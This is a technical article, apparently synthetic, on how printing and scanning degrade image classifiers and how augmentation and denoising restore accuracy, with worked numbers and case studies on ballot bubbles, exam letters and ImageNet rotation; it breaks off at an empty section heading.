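# Image classifiers on printed and scanned images, and training them with synthetic distortions

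## How printing and scanning change an image, and how the damage to a classifier is measured

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories. It may sort marks on a ballot into filled and empty, office pages into letters and invoices, or passport photographs into genuine and manipulated. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and developers usually train them on labelled images that have never been printed. In use, however, many of the images they classify have been printed and then scanned. Paulo, Proença and Neves note in *Printed and Scanned* (2026) that in some countries passport applicants still hand in a printed photograph, which the issuing office scans.

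The term print-scan refers to printing a digital image on paper and scanning the print to produce a new digital image. A classifier can lose accuracy on the new image even though it looks like the original to a person. Measured losses range from slight to near total. Developers commonly address this with augmentation, which means training the classifier on altered copies of its training images. For print-scan, they use software to make the copies resemble prints and scans.

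### From file to paper and back

A grey-scale portrait is stored as a grid of pixels, each a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An office laser printer has only black toner and cannot print grey, so its software replaces the greys with a pattern of tiny black dots, which cover much of the paper in the shadows and little of it in the highlights. This is called halftoning, and it works because the eye averages over the dots. Solanki, Madhow and colleagues (2006), in *‘Print and Scan’ Resilient Data Hiding in Images*, modelled laser printers and flatbed scanners in order to hide data in pictures so that it would survive printing and scanning. They describe halftoning as rounding every point to black or white and pushing the rounding error into the finest detail of the image, where human vision is not very sensitive. A neural network may be more sensitive to that detail than people are.

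A colour printer repeats the process with cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, and produces every other colour from overlapping dots of these four. The inks cannot reproduce some bright screen colours, so the printer substitutes similar ones.

Ink spreads beyond the intended edge of each printed dot, which makes the print darker than its source. This is called dot gain. It also has an optical form, in which light enters the bare paper between dots, scatters sideways and is absorbed by a dot from below, so each dot darkens an area larger than itself. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on ballot-reading software, describes small images of ballot bubbles that were visibly darker and noisier than the original files after being printed on a monochrome laser printer and scanned at 200 dots per inch. It attributes the noise to dithering (the printer's dot pattern) and to the limited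 set of values that the printer can put on paper.

The scanner reverses the process imperfectly. A lamp lights the sheet and a row of sensors measures the reflected light. Each sensor collects light from slightly more than its own pixel, which blurs the image, and adds random electrical noise. Software then adjusts the tones so that the scan looks right on a monitor, rounds each value to a whole number and often saves the result as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards fine detail. Because most classifiers expect images of one fixed size, another program usually shrinks or crops the scan. *WeVisDoc* (2026), which describes how a document-reading model was trained, lists halftone patterns, blur, stripes and contrast loss under printing, photocopying and scanning, and separately lists resizing, re-encoding and compression under digital transmission.

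Scanning can also rotate the image. A sheet rarely lies perfectly straight on the glass, and the rollers of a sheet-fed scanner can pull it through at an angle. This small tilt is called skew. A sheet scanned sideways or upside down produces an image turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Solanki and colleagues measure skew from the printed dots. Most laser printers place their black dots on a grid at 45 degrees, so the angle of that grid in a high-resolution scan shows the angle of the page.

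### The path as a formula

Write x for the original image and y for the scan. Then, roughly:

```
y = Q( g( k * R( H(x) ) ) + n )
```

The order of events runs from the inside out.

- H is halftone and ink. It turns the image into printed dots, with their spread and the limits of the ink set.
- R is rotation and shift, meaning the position of the sheet in the scanner, from slight skew to a half turn.
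- k is blur. The star stands for convolution: every point becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and k supplies the weights.
- g is the tone curve, which maps each brightness to another brightness by the same rule everywhere in the image.
- n is noise, a random amount added at each pixel.
- Q is resampling and rounding. It reads the result off on the pixel grid and rounds each value to a whole number.

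JPEG compression would come after Q, and the formula has no term for stains, folds or print showing through from the back of the sheet. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019) use a similar formula in *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources*. Theirs omits the position of the sheet but models noise in more detail, with one component that grows near edges and another that depends on how dark the pixel is.

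That extra care seems justified, because the plain "+ n" is the least realistic part of the formula. In *Experimental study of Print-and-Scan impact as random process*, Tkachenko, Puech and colleagues (2016) printed a black-and-white texture once and scanned the sheet 90 times. They also printed the same texture 30 times and scanned each sheet once. Subtracting one scan from another cancels the effects that repeat every time, including dot gain, and leaves only what varies. The differences had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10.2 grey levels for the repeated scans and 14.7 for the repeated prints. If printer and scanner noise are independent, these figures imply the two devices contribute about equally.

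The noise also did not follow the bell curve that engineers usually assume, and it behaved differently on black and white pixels, so it depends on the image. For the repeated prints, the cumulative distribution departed from the bell curve by up to 9 percentage points. That misfit is not trivial, although a statistical test on nine million samples will reject almost any exact curve. The fine black-and-white texture is a harsh test image, because a shift of a fraction of a pixel between two scans can register as noise.

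Researchers also disagree about k. Solanki and colleagues leave blur out of their model because, they argue, a laser printer at 600 dots per inch or more causes little of it. Ferrara and colleagues treat blur as the most visible change that print-scan produces. Differences in print scale probably explain part of the disagreement. Solanki and colleagues typically printed their pictures at 72 pixels per inch, so at 600 dots per inch each pixel covered a square about 8 dots wide. When a photograph is printed small, with many more pixels per inch, each pixel covers fewer dots and the same amount of blur affects it more.

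### One grey patch in numbers

Suppose a printer places 1,200 dots per inch and a scanner reads 200 pixels per inch. Each scanned pixel then spans 1,200 / 200 = 6 dots in each direction, or 36 dots in all. To make 30 percent grey, the printer inks about 11 of those 36 dots (0.3 × 36 = 10.8) and leaves the rest as bare paper.

If the ink spreads until it covers 50 percent of the paper instead of 30, the dot gain is 20 points, which is ordinary for the middle tones in commercial printing. The pixel then looks as if it held 18 dots. If bare paper reads 255 and solid ink reads 0, the patch scans at 128 instead of about 0.7 × 255 = 179.

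The tone curve changes these figures again. A common correction for monitors raises brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) to the power 1/2.2, which would turn 179 and 128 into about 217 and 186. The gap between them shrinks from 51 levels to 31, but the patch with dot gain is still clearly darker. Printing software can compensate for dot gain in advance, though a correction made for one machine and one kind of paper may not suit another.

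Scanned pixels often do not catch an average sample of dots, although the arithmetic so far assumes they do. If a printer groups its dots into 150 clusters per inch, each cluster sits in a cell 8 dots wide, while the scanner's pixels are 6 dots wide, so the alignment between the two grids changes from pixel to pixel. With a square cluster in the middle of each cell and a pixel edge lined up with a cell edge, ink coverage in the same 30 percent patch varies from about 16 percent in some pixels to 49 percent in others, before blur evens it out. This variation gives a flat grey area a regular ripple, or moiré. Scanner software often includes a "descreening" option to suppress it. *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* used that option and deliberately scanned at low resolution to keep the dot grid of a 1,200-dpi laser printer out of its images.

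Solanki and colleagues compared the frequencies in pictures before and after printing and scanning, using several laser printers and a range of resolutions. Low frequencies, which represent broad areas of light and shade, survived much better than high frequencies, which represent fine texture. Strong low-frequency components kept roughly their original strength, but weak components were lost even at low frequencies. A person presumably sees no important change because the shapes are all still there.

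### Why a classifier can fail on a picture that looks the same

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels on the training images. This process doesn't favour the features a person would use. If a faint texture accompanies one label throughout the training set, the network may come to depend on it, even if the texture has nothing to do with the object in the picture.

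Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a classifier learned from and those it meets in use. Printing and scanning change an image's pixels but not its correct label. Suppose a classifier has learned from clean files to label a patch "dark" when its value is below 150. The 30 percent grey patch has a value of 179 in the clean file, so the classifier labels it "light". Dot gain lowers the value to 128, and the label changes to "dark". The same error occurs on every such patch from that printer, so averaging over more scans would not help.

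Real networks combine thousands of features, some of which survive printing and scanning better than others. Paulo and colleagues tested detectors of morphs, which are face images blended from two or more people so that each can pass as the subject. They link the worst failure to that detector's reliance on fine frequency patterns, which halftoning and scanner resampling disturb. Face-recognition systems given the same scans still matched morphs to the people in them, which the researchers tentatively attribute to those systems' use of coarser facial structure. How much a classifier suffers therefore depends on which features it relies on, and its accuracy on clean files is little help in predicting this.

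### Training on altered copies

Ordinary training looks for the internal settings θ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's output f(x) for an image x departs from the correct label c. Augmentation puts a random transformation t in between:

```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, c) and t of  L( f_θ( t(x) ), c )
```

The training program draws a new t each time it uses an image, so during training the network receives the same portrait at many tilts, blurs and brightnesses, always with the same label. If the aim is robustness to print-scan, t can be the formula for y above, with the blur width, tone curve, tilt and noise drawn at random. Because the objective minimises an average, the loss on a rare transformation can stay high even when the average is low. The objective also includes only the transformations that can be drawn.

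The transformation t must also leave the correct label unchanged. *Surface Defect Classification in Real-Time Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) calls such transformations "label-preserving", which is the standard term. Whether a transformation qualifies depends on the task. Rotating a picture of a cat by 180 degrees doesn't change its label, but rotating a 6 turns it into a 9. If blur erases a faint pencil tick from a ballot bubble, the image shows an empty bubble but is still labelled "filled", and a network trained on it learns the wrong answer. *WeVisDoc* rejects altered pages that have lost content, or reduces the expected answer to what is still visible.

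Some labels change, which is acceptable if the change can be calculated. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test set for programs that extract fields from business documents, includes 38 documents artificially degraded to resemble poor scans. The builders kept the text values unchanged, because noise does not alter the total on an invoice. But the labels also include boxes that mark where words sit on the page, and these move when the page tilts, so the builders recomputed the corners from the known rotation and perspective. They left out creases and the curvature of bound books because no exact formula gives a box's new position after those distortions.

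### Where the distorted images come from

Developers have three sources of distorted training images: simulators they build by hand, simulators that a network learns, and real scans.

Ferrara and colleagues describe a hand-built simulator, a program that applies chosen distortions and needs no real scans for training. They picked its settings by eye so that the output resembled a set of professionally printed and scanned portraits. Their tone curve lightens a mid-grey of 128 to about 181 on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas printing and scanning darkened the ballot bubbles. A simulator that only darkens images, on the theory that dot gain darkens prints, would therefore miss some real combinations of printer and scanner. Ferrara and colleagues also compared frequency content for one portrait. The correlation with the real scan was 0.77 for the digital file and 0.93 for the simulated scan. The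 simulation made this portrait more like its real scan, but one portrait is weak evidence.

*Augraphy* (Groleau, Chee and colleagues, 2022) is a free software library for office documents, with 26 distortions in three phases. The ink phase contains effects such as streaks from an empty cartridge, the paper phase adds texture and uneven light, and the last phase imitates folding, faxing and dirty photocopiers. Each distortion has its own probability, so one clean page can yield many variants. The developers chose the default settings after looking through several thousand images. *Synth-JDoc* (2026), a synthetic dataset of Japanese pages for text recognition, uses this library alongside a simpler imitation of scanning. The simpler method uses random noise for paper texture, rotation and perspective for a crooked sheet, and occasional blur.

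A learned simulator is a neural network trained on real examples to make a digital image look printed and scanned. Mitkovski, Merkle and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation of Print-Scan Transformations for Face Images based on Conditional Adversarial Networks*, printed and scanned parts of two public face databases with several combinations of printer and scanner, then trained two networks on the results. One network produces imitation scans from digital images, the other is trained to distinguish them from real scans, and each improves by competing with the other. The method can learn quirks of a device that nobody thought to program. However, it needs real scans for training, which Ferrara and colleagues count as a point in favour of their own formula. Anyone can adapt the formula to another device by changing a few numbers.

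Collecting real pairs, which are digital images matched with scans of their own prints, is slow. For *Descanning* (2024), Cha, Haider and colleagues scanned magazine pages by hand on four scanners and found the publisher's original files online. The scans did not line up with the files, because margins differ and paper crumples, and comparing misaligned images pixel by pixel would mostly measure the misalignment. So they aligned each pair with software, inspected the results, discarded the bad matches, cut out squares of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and aligned those again. This produced 18,360 pairs. The test images came from two scanners not used for training, which makes the test a fairer guide to performance on unfamiliar equipment. The pairs were made for restoring scans to their original state, but they also show six kinds of damage that a simulator has to imitate: halftone patterns, shifted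 colours, distorted texture, print showing through from the back, specks from outside, and noise from the scanner itself.

In practice, the categories overlap. *Print Defect Mapping with Semantic Segmentation* (2020) uses a hand-built simulator but fits its colour change to real printed and scanned test pages. Cha and colleagues trained one version of their model on three quarters real pairs and one quarter synthetic pairs to help it cope with new scanners. Even where real scans are too scarce for training, they serve as a check, because simulated damage can be milder than real damage. For example, *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) reports that its document reader did far better on simulated scans than on real ones.

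### Accuracy, equal error rate and mean corruption error

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. If it labels 940 out of 1,000 ballot bubbles correctly, its accuracy is 94 percent and its error is 6 percent. When accuracy starts high, even a small drop can mean many more mistakes. A fall from 99 to 90 percent increases them tenfold. A useless classifier can also have high accuracy when one category dominates. If 950 of the 1,000 bubbles are empty, a program that always answers "empty" scores 95 percent.

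Detectors with two categories usually produce a score, and an operator chooses a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more morphs but also wrongly flags more genuine photographs. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally frequent, and a lower EER is better. Suppose five genuine photographs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five morphs score 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, where a higher score means "more likely a morph". At a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one genuine photograph in five and misses one morph in five, so the EER is 20 percent.

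A detector that assigned scores at random would have an EER of about 50 percent. A higher EER means that the scores do carry information about which images are morphs, but tend to be higher for genuine photographs. If the two sets of scores in the example are exchanged, so that the genuine photographs have the high numbers, the detector wrongly flags four in five genuine photographs and misses four in five morphs at the same threshold, for an EER of 80 percent. Before the exchange, the morph had the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one morph and one genuine photograph. Afterward, it has the higher score in only 2.

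Paulo and colleagues report that this happened with a real detector, whose EER rose from 5.10 percent on digital files to 77.51 percent after printing and scanning at 600 dots per inch. Inverting its verdicts would help with only some morphs, because the figure is an average over six ways of making them. The EER was 100 percent for three of these, a complete reversal, and 99.60 percent for a fourth, but it stayed below 50 percent for the other two, where inversion would make the results worse. An EER can also be optimistic, because the evaluator finds the balancing threshold after seeing the test scores. A passport office would have to fix its threshold in advance, perhaps on digital files, and printing and scanning may shift all the scores to one side of it.

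Mean corruption error (mCE) summarises a classifier's performance over many distortions. For each distortion, the classifier's error is divided by that of a fixed baseline classifier on the same distorted images, and the mCE is the average of these ratios. The division keeps distortions that are hard for every classifier from dominating the result. Suppose a classifier's error is 30 percent under blur, 40 percent under noise and 45 percent under rotation, and the baseline's is 60, 50 and 50 percent. The ratios are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so the mCE is about 73 percent. An mCE of 100 percent would mean that the classifier matches the baseline on average.

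The mCE can improve while the error under one distortion gets worse. If new training cuts the error under blur to 12 percent, leaves noise at 40 and raises rotation to 55, the ratios become 0.2, 0.8 and 1.1, and the mCE falls to 70 percent. The classifier is now more robust by that measure, but it makes more mistakes than before on pages that were scanned crooked.

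## Ballot marks and handwritten letters on scanned forms

A classifier that reads forms usually chooses from a small set of classes. A ballot bubble is empty or filled, and an answer box on an exam may hold one of 26 capital letters. In two such cases, researchers measured a large drop in accuracy on scanned paper and then recovered most of it using quite different methods.

Most ballot scanners in the United States measure the average shading inside each bubble and count a vote if it exceeds a preset threshold. In *Improving the Accuracy of Ballot Scanners Using Supervised Learning*, Barretto, Chown and colleagues (2021) built an imitation of such a scanner and compared it with a small convolutional network, which slides filters across an image to find local patterns such as the diagonal strokes of an X. The imitation scanner counted a vote at 35 percent shading or more and sent bubbles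 between 12 and 35 percent to human reviewers. On 68,612 bubbles from Humboldt County, California, the network made 24 mistakes and the shading rule made 72, assuming the reviewers decided every referred case correctly.

Barretto and colleagues then trained a second network on ballots from Pueblo County, Colorado, which had a different style of bubble and came from scanners that responded very differently to light and dark. They considered retraining necessary but gave no score for the Humboldt network on Pueblo ballots, so the difference in its accuracy between the two counties is unknown.

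### A thousand bubbles through a laser printer

*Busting the Paper Ballot* measured a gap of this kind directly. Its images were 35,429 empty and 7,250 filled bubbles from Connecticut ballots, each 40 × 50 pixels and labeled by an optical ballot scanner. The researchers also generated 423,703 "swatches", artificial noise patterns close to the border between a mark and a non-mark, and trained the classifiers on bubbles and swatches together. The print test used 500 empty and 500 filled bubbles and no swatches.

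The researchers arranged the bubbles half an inch apart on letter-size sheets and printed them on a monochrome HP laser printer at 1,200 dots per inch. A Fujitsu scanner with an automatic feeder read the sheets in greyscale at 200 dots per inch. To correct the scanner's tones, the researchers scanned calibration sheets with known colours and built a profile from the differences between the scanned and known colours. Software then aligned each page and cut out the bubbles.

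The test covered four kinds of classifier. The simplest was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which multiplies each of the 2,000 pixels by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The others were a small three-layer convolutional network, a 20-layer convolutional network called ResNet-20, and Twins, a transformer that relates different parts of the image to one another. The table gives accuracy on the thousand bubbles before and after printing, with and without the denoiser, a network that cleans the image before the classifier receives it.

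| Classifier | Digital | Digital, denoised | Printed | Printed, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.806 | 0.924 |
| Small convolutional network | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-20 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.764 | 0.996 |
| Twins transformer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.855 | 1.000 |

Guessing would score 0.500 on this balanced set, so the small convolutional network lost half of its advantage over guessing. Its perfect score on the digital images did not predict this drop. Classifier size doesn't explain the losses. Twins has about 56 million adjustable parameters and lost 14.5 points, while the SVM has 2,001 and lost 13.1, though it started from a lower score. With 1,000 images, chance can move a score near 0.75 by almost 3 points in either direction, so the difference between the two convolutional networks means little.

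In an election, it matters whether a classifier mistakes empty bubbles for filled ones or the reverse. The prints came out darker than the files, which suggests the first kind of error. If all 250 of the small network's errors were of this kind, it counted half of the empty bubbles as votes. The evidence is better for the SVM, because *Busting the Paper Ballot* also gives its accuracy on 500 empty bubbles alone. That accuracy is 0.874 (63 errors) before printing and 0.848 (76 errors) after printing and denoising. Both error counts equal those for the full set of 1,000 bubbles. If these are the same 500 empty bubbles as in the full set, the SVM's only mistakes were to count empty bubbles as votes.

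A test with equal numbers of empty and filled bubbles also overstates how accurate a classifier that errs mainly on empty bubbles would be on the Connecticut collection, where about 83 percent of bubbles are empty. An error rate of 15.2 percent on empty bubbles and zero on filled ones gives an accuracy of about 92 percent on the balanced test, but about 87 percent at the collection's proportions.

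### Cleaning the image instead of retraining the classifier

Instead of using augmentation, the ballot researchers changed the incoming image so that it resembled the training images. Their denoiser is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a smaller internal description and rebuilds it from that. They trained it on 10,000 real pairs, each consisting of a bubble before printing and the same bubble after printing and scanning. They added 10,000 digital bubbles paired with themselves. Write x for a digital bubble, y for the scan of its print and D for the denoiser. Training then looks for

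```
minimise over D:   average of ( D(y) - x )²  over 10,000 printed bubbles
                 + average of ( D(x) - x )²  over 10,000 digital bubbles
```

where the square is an average over the pixels of the image. The first term teaches the network to undo the printing. The second teaches it to leave an unprinted image alone.

Without the second term, a denoiser trained only on printed bubbles would learn to lighten the grey patch from 128, its value in the scan, to about 179, its value in the file. It would do the same to a pencil stroke that really has a value of 128 in an image that never went through the laser printer, and a faint vote might disappear. A ballot counter may receive both kinds of image, because municipalities that run out of commercially printed ballots print more on ordinary office machines.

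With both terms, the same input value needs two different outputs, depending on whether it comes from a print or an original. A fixed tone curve gives only one output per input, so the network has to use the surrounding pixels, where noise and traces of the dot pattern may indicate a print. When those pixels don't show which it is, the output that minimises expected squared error lies between the two. For a patch equally likely to be a print or an original, the best output for an input of 128 is about 154, halfway between 128 and 179. This averaging also tends to soften edges, which may be why the cleaned bubbles were less sharp than the originals.

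The denoiser recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. On prints, the small convolutional network and Twins returned to 1.000, ResNet-20 reached 0.996 and the SVM reached 0.924. On digital images, the denoiser reduced the three neural networks' accuracy only slightly, but the SVM fell from 0.937 to 0.913, or 24 more errors per thousand.

Cleaning the input let all four classifiers keep their original parameters and share one denoiser. An election official can also look at a cleaned bubble, whereas the effect of augmentation is hidden in the classifier's parameters. However, the denoiser is trained to match pixels, without regard to the vote. A thin tick covers few pixels, so erasing it adds little to the squared error even though it changes how the bubble is read. The print test included neither ticks nor crosses. Among the Humboldt ballots that Barretto and colleagues labelled by hand,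 8.5 percent of the marks were not properly filled bubbles, and such marks are the main reason to prefer a neural network to a shading rule.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* doesn't compare cleaning with augmentation. The printed bubbles had known labels, so the researchers could have trained the classifiers on them directly, or on digital bubbles darkened by software. Either might have worked as well as the denoiser. The scores of 1.000 show that the damage was reversible for this task, but not that denoising was the best way to reverse it.

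### A second printing, and a second printer

The "digital" bubbles were scans of paper ballots that a commercial vendor had printed and people had filled in by hand. The classifiers therefore learned from scans, and did well on other scans from the same source. The test added a second round of printing and scanning, with a different printer and scanner, so the fall from 1.000 to 0.750 reflects a change of printing process more than a change from file to paper.

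The second trip through the printer and scanner was also harsher in one respect than a real ballot's single trip. On a real ballot, the background is bare paper and the voter adds solid ink. In the test, the laser printer halftoned an image of the paper, including the darker backgrounds from coloured ballot stock, and reproduced the pen marks in toner. Some of the darkening probably came from this and would not occur on a ballot printed from the original layout.

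A test with one printer and one scanner can't show how much the accuracy loss varies between machines. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, repeated the test with a different HP laser printer and a different scanner from the Fujitsu line, and the loss was much smaller. They chose 1,000 bubbles that the classifiers had read correctly from the digital files, so the starting accuracy was 1.000. After printing and scanning, and before any denoising, ResNet-20 scored 0.972, the other two neural networks scored 0.971 and 0.969, and a linear SVM scored 0.936. ResNet-20 made 28 errors per thousand prints, compared with 236 in the earlier test.

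Besides using different machines, Kamal and colleagues trained on more realistic doubtful marks, such as ticks, crosses and pen rests, in place of the swatches. They also mixed empty and filled bubbles on every page and printed a black bar at the bottom, because pages with only empty bubbles had caused trouble with contrast. Scanner software often adjusts contrast according to what is on the page. If a page has nothing darker than a thin outline, the adjustment can turn faint greys into strong ones, and the same bubble then scans differently depending on its neighbours. The 2025 description of the page layout mentions neither precaution. Automatic contrast, rather than ink, may have caused a good part of the original loss, but nobody has varied the two separately.

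The prints in the second test were much better, so the denoiser had less to repair, and it helped some classifiers more than others. It raised the accuracy of the SVM to 0.977 and that of CaiT, a transformer, to 0.994. ResNet-20 classified only four more bubbles per thousand correctly, and VGG-16, another convolutional network, only one more. After denoising, ResNet-20 still made 24 errors per thousand and VGG-16 made 28. Both error rates were higher than ResNet-20's after denoising in the first test, despite the better prints.

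### Exam letters that were too small

The other case, from *Intelligent Character Recognition of Handwritten Forms with Deep Neural Networks* (Grabowski, 2023), is about grading paper exams at Offenburg University in Germany and involves no laser-printed copies of the marks. Students wrote one capital letter per question in a small printed table at the bottom of the page. The pages were scanned at 300 dots per inch, and software located the table using two printed text markers, cut out each cell at a fixed position and resized it to 28 × 28 pixels.

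Grabowski used EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters, for training. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (*EMNIST*, 2017) derived it from an older American government database, using the procedure that had produced the MNIST set of handwritten digits. A convolutional network trained on EMNIST read 89.02 percent of held-out EMNIST characters correctly but scored 44.46 percent on the exam cells.

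Comparing the two sets of images showed that the main cause was letter size. EMNIST characters nearly fill their frame, but students seldom use the whole cell, so the exam letters were smaller. A convolutional network handles shifted letters fairly well because it applies the same filters at every position, but it has no comparable mechanism for size. A filter that responds to a stroke three pixels wide may not respond to the same stroke when it is one pixel wide.

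Grabowski shrank the training letters by random factors of up to 3, so a letter 24 pixels high could become as small as 8 pixels. Accuracy on the 2,285 letters that students had written inside their exam cells rose to 81.93 percent, from about 1,016 correct to 1,872. This transformation alone closed more than four fifths of the accuracy gap between EMNIST and the exams, without new scans or any model of ink, blur or noise.

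That figure is probably somewhat optimistic for new exams, since Grabowski found the problem by inspecting the same 49 exams that supplied the score, but the gain is too large for this to account for all of it. More seriously, the 2,285 letters exclude the 14 percent that students wrote outside the cells, usually to correct an answer. If those count as failures, the system read 70.75 percent correctly.

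### Cell borders and crooked pages

Some of the remaining errors came from letters that stuck out of their cell, so the crop cut off part of them. Others came from pages scanned at an angle. The tilt hardly changes a letter's shape, but it moves the cell away from where the program cuts. A one-degree tilt raises one end of a 10-centimetre-wide table about 1.7 millimetres above the other, or roughly 20 pixels at 300 dots per inch. Part of the table's border then lands inside the crop, and the training images contained no borders.

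Another approach is to clean the input by finding each letter, cropping tightly around it and enlarging it to the size of an EMNIST character. Grabowski initially avoided this because border fragments and stray dots would interfere with the cropping, but later tried a version of it with YOLOv5, a network that locates objects in images. YOLOv5 found 2,634 of 2,646 letters, including those outside the table. But the classifier, which was no longer trained on shrunken letters, read only 1,733 of them correctly, or about 66 percent. The tight crops had corrected the size of the letters but also made the border lines more prominent. This score is 16 points lower than the earlier one. The two aren't strictly comparable because they cover slightly different sets of letters, but that difference probably doesn't explain the drop.

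The next version included the borders in the training images. Grabowski scanned empty tables and used software to paste EMNIST letters in, above and below the cells, with random stretching, thinner strokes and rotation of up to 10 degrees. Grabowski trained YOLOv5 on 12,533 of these composites to find and read the letters in one step. The overall rate rose to 84.46 percent, and to 88.28 percent after changes to the letter collection, including an extra form of F and examples of crossed-out letters. Because Grabowski introduced the borders, rotation, stroke width changes and single-step reading together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

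A small difference between the composites and real exams still caused errors. Grabowski (2026) found in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* that a YOLOv5 detector, tested on a larger set of 61 exams, sometimes read an F as an E when the cell's bottom line ran along the foot of the letter. The pasting program had placed letters without regard to that line, so the detector had not learned to tell a border from a stroke. The detector correctly read 90.93 percent of 3,141 answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model from Google that accepts images and written instructions, correctly read 97.77 percent from the page image alone, without any training on these forms. Another general model, xAI's Grok-4.3, scored 89.59 percent on the same pages, slightly below the detector.

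### Real pairs or one missing transformation

The ballot researchers closed their gap without working out its cause, because real pairs contain the darkening, the dots, the noise and any other effects of the machines in the right proportions. The exam gap had one dominant cause that a person could see by comparing a few images, and a few lines of code fixed it. Looking at the images first takes almost no effort, and the ballot prints also looked different, since they were plainly darker. A test with darkened training bubbles, or with a simple brightness correction before classification, would have shown how much of the loss came from tone alone.

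Real pairs are much easier to collect for small marks than for whole pages. Kamal and colleagues fitted up to 96 bubbles on a sheet, so 10,000 pairs take about 105 sheets. The method's greater weakness is that the pairs are tied to the machines that made them. A denoiser fitted to one printer's dots may do little for another's, whereas a developer who knows that letters are too small can shrink them for any scanner.

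The UConn Voter Center's *Voting Bubbles with Marginal Marks* (2026) replaces the earlier Connecticut collection and includes printed and rescanned versions of all 42,679 greyscale training images and 10,652 validation images, with ticks, crosses and scribbles among them. Researchers can now make a direct comparison by training one classifier on the rescanned prints, another on software-darkened bubbles and a third on images passed through a denoiser, then counting how many ticks each one misses.

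## Printed photographs and turned images

A ballot classifier chooses between two classes, but researchers commonly test classifiers of everyday photographs on ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories, including volcano, soccer ball and tree frog. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's highest-ranked category is correct.

Few experiments isolate the effect of printing on this score. In a 2016 study of deliberately manipulated images, researchers printed ImageNet pictures and photographed the prints with a phone. An Inception network, a leading design at the time, was several percentage points less accurate on the photographs of unmanipulated pictures than on the originals. Because the researchers used a phone instead of a scanner, this loss includes any effects of lighting and camera angle.

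### One degree and half a turn

Printing and scanning can also turn a picture, and the size of the turn matters a great deal. Skew is usually a degree or two. A letter-size page is 11 inches long, so at 200 dots per inch its scan is 2,200 pixels long. If the page pivots by one degree around one end, the other end moves sideways by

```
2,200 × tan(1°) = 2,200 × 0.01746 ≈ 38 pixels
```

or almost 5 millimetres. The Connecticut ballot bubbles measured 40 × 50 pixels at this resolution, so a program that cut out a bubble at a fixed position near the far end would miss most of it. As with the exam letters, the mark's own shape hardly changes. A classifier that receives the whole page shrunk to 224 pixels sees the far end move by about 4 pixels. Skew is therefore mainly a problem for programs that look for things in fixed places.

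Turning an image by 90 or 180 degrees moves every pixel exactly into another pixel's place, so software can reverse the turn without any loss. But the turn also changes the direction of every edge and object in the picture, and a classifier trained on upright pictures may have had no similar examples in its training data.

### Why shifts do less harm than rotations

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. Write x for the image, k for a filter, S for a shift and R for a rotation. Away from the borders of the image,

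```
shift:      k * S(x) = S( k * x )
rotation:   k * R(x) = R( R⁻¹(k) * x )
```

The first line means that shifting the picture just shifts the filter's responses. The second means that rotating the picture gives the responses of a filter turned the opposite way, and the network may not have that filter.

A 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges can have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch whose columns have the values 0, 1 and 1, its response is 3. If the patch turns by 90 degrees, each row holds a single value, so the −1 and the 1 cancel and the response is 0. After a half turn the response is −3, which most networks replace with 0. A tilt of one degree moves an edge by only a twentieth of a pixel across the filter, so the first layers' responses barely change. Later layers combine responses from distant parts of the picture, where the displacement is larger.

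In practice, networks do not tolerate shifts perfectly either, partly because they discard positions as they shrink the image from layer to layer. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on shifted and rotated images in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.0 percent on the original images, 73.2 percent after random shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height, and 67.9 percent after random rotations of up to 30 degrees. The comparison agrees with the formula, but it is only suggestive because no particular shift is equivalent to a particular rotation.

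### What software rotation adds

Researchers usually test rotation by rotating digital files, which has side effects that tilting a sheet of paper does not. After most rotations, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate, typically by mixing the four nearest pixels. If a black line (value 0) one pixel wide on a white background (255) falls halfway between two columns, it becomes a grey line two pixels wide with a value of about 128. These tests therefore expose the classifier to some blur as well as rotation.

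The other side effect is empty corners. If a square image turns by an angle θ inside a frame of the same size, the picture covers this share of the frame:

```
2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)
```

Rotating an image by 30 degrees within its original frame leaves about 15 percent of the frame empty, compared with less than 1 percent at one degree. Software often fills the gap with black, whereas a scanner records its lid or whatever else lies next to the sheet.

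Engstrom and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls because parts of the picture rotate out of the frame. They placed each ImageNet picture on a black canvas large enough to keep all of it, and trained a network on these canvases. Missing content was evidently not the main cause, since random shifts and rotations reduced accuracy from 73.6 to 46.6 percent with the canvas, a much larger drop than from 76.0 to 63.4 percent without it.

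They also tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture. Networks trained with one kind of filling did significantly worse on images with the other, although the filling has nothing to do with the object. A network trained on software rotations with black corners might therefore do worse on tilted scans with white ones. Networks trained on a mix of the two fillings did about as well as the better of the single-filling networks, so varying the corners during training is an easy precaution.

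### How much accuracy rotation costs

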